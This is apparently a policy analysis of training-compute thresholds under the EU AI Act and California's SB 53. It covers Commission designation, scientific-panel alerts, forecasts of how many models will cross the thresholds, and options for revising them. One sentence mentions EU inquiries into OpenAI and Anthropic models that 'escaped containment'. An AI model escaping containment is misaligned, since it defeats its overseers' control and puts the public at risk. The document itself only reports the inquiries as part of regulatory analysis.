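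Users can also combine models. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes researchers who connected six open models so that each could see the others' answers. The combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of chat quality at a lower running cost, although each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 operations. Chat quality is very different from the ability to help with a weapon, but a regulator who tests the six models separately would not learn what they can do together.

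Lowering the training threshold is a poor way to account for the capability a model gains by computing for longer when it is used, because that gain depends on how much the user is willing to spend. Capability tests are a better place to count it, and the EU Code of Practice calls for tests that allow the model this extra computation.

### Designating a model in the EU

The AI Act deals with strong models below the threshold through designation. The legal test, in the European Commission's text of Article 51, is whether the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities. The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

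- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
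- the number of registered end users

The Annex does not weight these criteria or set passing scores for them. Compute is one of them, so a low figure can count in the provider's favour but does not decide the outcome. The Commission can update the list by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Its research centre has commissioned work that could inform an update, including a study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

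The Commission can begin on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must identify a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

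The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. At least half the members plus one must support an alert, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it does none of these, it closes the alert, and the regulation gives the panel no appeal. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the AI Office can delay the deadline by asking for more information.

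If the panel lacks evidence, its rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) can ask the AI Office to get documents from the provider. At least a third of the panel's members must agree, and the request must show that the rapporteur can't do the work without the documents. The AI Office can refuse. A panel that suspects a small closed model is dangerous may therefore depend on the AI Office for the evidence it needs to persuade the office to act.

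After a successful alert, the European Commission must still decide separately whether to designate the model, and Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. According to the Commission, the extra duties begin when it informs the provider of the designation. They are not backdated to when the model became capable enough, unlike when a provider crosses the compute threshold and fails to notify the Commission.

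Suppose a company releases an open model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations on 1 March 2027. Outside researchers take a month to find that it matches the leading models, and the panel sends its alert on 1 May. The AI Office decides on 15 May to evaluate the model. If the evaluation and the provider's chance to respond take ten weeks, the Commission could designate the model at the end of July. By then people would have been downloading it for five months, and the provider could not retrieve those copies, whatever duties it then had.

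The provider could ask for reassessment from the end of January 2028, when the six-month wait ended. It could point out that much better models had appeared in the meantime, but it couldn't rely on an old test result it had forgotten to submit. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, the Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reassess.

### What designation can miss

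Designation mostly helps with small models that keep up with the frontier. A dangerous model that is well behind the leaders doesn't easily fit the legal test, since its capabilities are not equivalent to theirs. The Commission could argue that its impact is equivalent, especially if it has many users, but a weapons expert could also misuse a model with few users. The panel's other ground for an alert, a concrete risk at Union level, is more useful here because it doesn't require the model to be among the best. Such an alert could lead the AI Office to investigate, though it would not by itself impose the extra duties.

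The notification rules also leave a gap. On a literal reading, a small model that matched the leaders would already be in the class, since high-impact capabilities are enough to qualify. But the European Commission says in its guidelines that, for now, a provider must notify it only if a model crosses 10^25 operations or if the provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider of a model like R1 therefore has no duty to notify the Commission, even if it knows from its own tests how good the model is.

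Other information differs between closed and open models. The AI Office can request technical documentation for closed models, but independent researchers have little access to the models themselves. Many open models are exempt from the duty to provide that documentation, though outsiders can test them freely.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or qualified alert. The panel has existed only since 1 June 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes its members as still deciding the scope of their first work in November. So far they have contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries about OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped containment. Those companies are at the frontier, so the inquiries are little evidence of how the panel would find a dangerous model from a smaller company.

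California left such models to future laws and asks for very little information about them in the meantime. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This encouragement doesn't apply to a company that has never trained a model above that number.

### The case for a higher number

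The opposite complaint about a fixed threshold is that it catches too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports that Epoch AI's data showed about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two above 10^26. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26, the interval is 45 to 148.

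Going from 30 to 165 models means adding an average of about 37 a year, with more in the later years. If the AI Office's small safety staff had to fully assess the provider's report for each model, and perhaps decide on a rebuttal, they would have less and less time for the few most advanced models.

Many of the additional models would also be unremarkable by the time they appeared. A training run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations was close to the largest in the world in early 2023, but in 2028 it may be a routine project for a company far behind the leaders.

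The forecast starts from the total compute used for AI each year and assumes median growth of about 4.1 times a year. That figure is a weighted average of a detailed projection (3.4 times) and the historical trend in training (6.3 times), with the projection given three times as much weight. For 2025 and 2026, the forecast assigns 40% of total compute to training released models, and for the next two years, 30%. It then divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

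The result depends heavily on what share of each year's training compute goes into the largest single run. At most two companies can train a model of that size if the share is 50%, and at most 20 can if it is 5%. The forecast allows any share in between, which helps explain the wide intervals.

The AI Office's future caseload may differ from these numbers. The database includes only notable models, so the count may be too low. It may also be too high, because some of the models will never be offered in the EU, and image and video generators may not be general-purpose. The Commission treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, which should reduce the number of separate cases. The historical data also predate the shift of compute toward post-training. Still, an increase is hard to dispute, because even the bottom of the interval is more than three times the April 2025 count.

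### Fixed, scheduled or relative

Legislators can keep the threshold fixed, raise it on a timetable, or tie it to the largest training run so far. The table compares these options, assuming the largest run used 4 × 10^26 operations in the first year and this figure quadruples annually. The last row shows the compute needed each year to match a model that took 10^25 operations in the first year, if efficiency triples annually.

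| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Scheduled threshold, doubling each year | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Relative threshold, a tenth of the largest run | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Compute that gives the same capability | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

A fixed number is the easiest to plan for, but it produces the fastest growth in cases. A timetable is nearly as predictable, because a company can look up the threshold for the year in which it will train. But legislators have to guess years ahead how fast training compute will grow, and the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 shows that a company can depart from the trend.

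The relative threshold would do most to keep the regulator's workload stable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of six to 35. But a company planning a run would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. The Commission could solve this by publishing the threshold once a year, since providers above it already have to report their compute estimates to the Commission. It would have to round the number, because anyone could multiply an exact tenth of the largest run by ten and learn a trade secret.

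A relative threshold has a worse problem. If one company trained a model with ten times as much compute as anyone before, the threshold would rise tenfold, and models that had been near the frontier the day before could fall below it despite being just as dangerous. The Commission could apply the old threshold to runs already under way, but every later model of the same kind would fall below the new one.

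The last two rows of the table move in opposite directions. The threshold has to rise with the largest training runs to keep picking out models among the most advanced, but it has to fall as methods improve to keep picking out models that can do a particular dangerous thing, so no single revision can achieve both. Starting from 10^25, a threshold that rose fourfold each year would reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years, while one that fell threefold each year would reach 1.1 × 10^24, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

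The EU would probably do better to handle the two problems separately. The Commission could raise the compute threshold as frontier runs grow, and add a capability benchmark that obliges a provider to notify it whatever the model's size. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend the threshold and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, which could create new reasons to notify, according to the guidelines. A provider could try to avoid the duty by running the benchmark badly or not at all, so outsiders would need to be able to run it on any released model. Outside testing would still come too late for open models unless providers also had to run the benchmark before release.

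### Who can change the number

Under Article 51, the European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and "shall" do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Algorithmic improvements let smaller runs produce strong models, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware lets more companies afford large runs, which is a reason to raise it.

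Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, adds that the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society, and that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission has some evidence from its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), which coordinated six expert reports on classifying models, including one on training compute thresholds.

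Under Article 97, either the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it would roughly double in those six months. The Commission should therefore choose a number with the following year or two in mind.

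The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the changes that the Digital Omnibus law made to other parts of the Act.

California's Legislature decides whether to change the definitions in SB 53, after advice from the state's Department of Technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider scientific developments, thresholds used elsewhere, and the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must follow it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

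The instructions favour a higher number. SB 53 instructs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the definition of a frontier developer on companies at the frontier. The department could follow these instructions closely and recommend 10^27 operations without having to examine what models below 10^26 had become able to do. The state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due from the same date, won't provide this information, because developers have to report only incidents involving frontier models.
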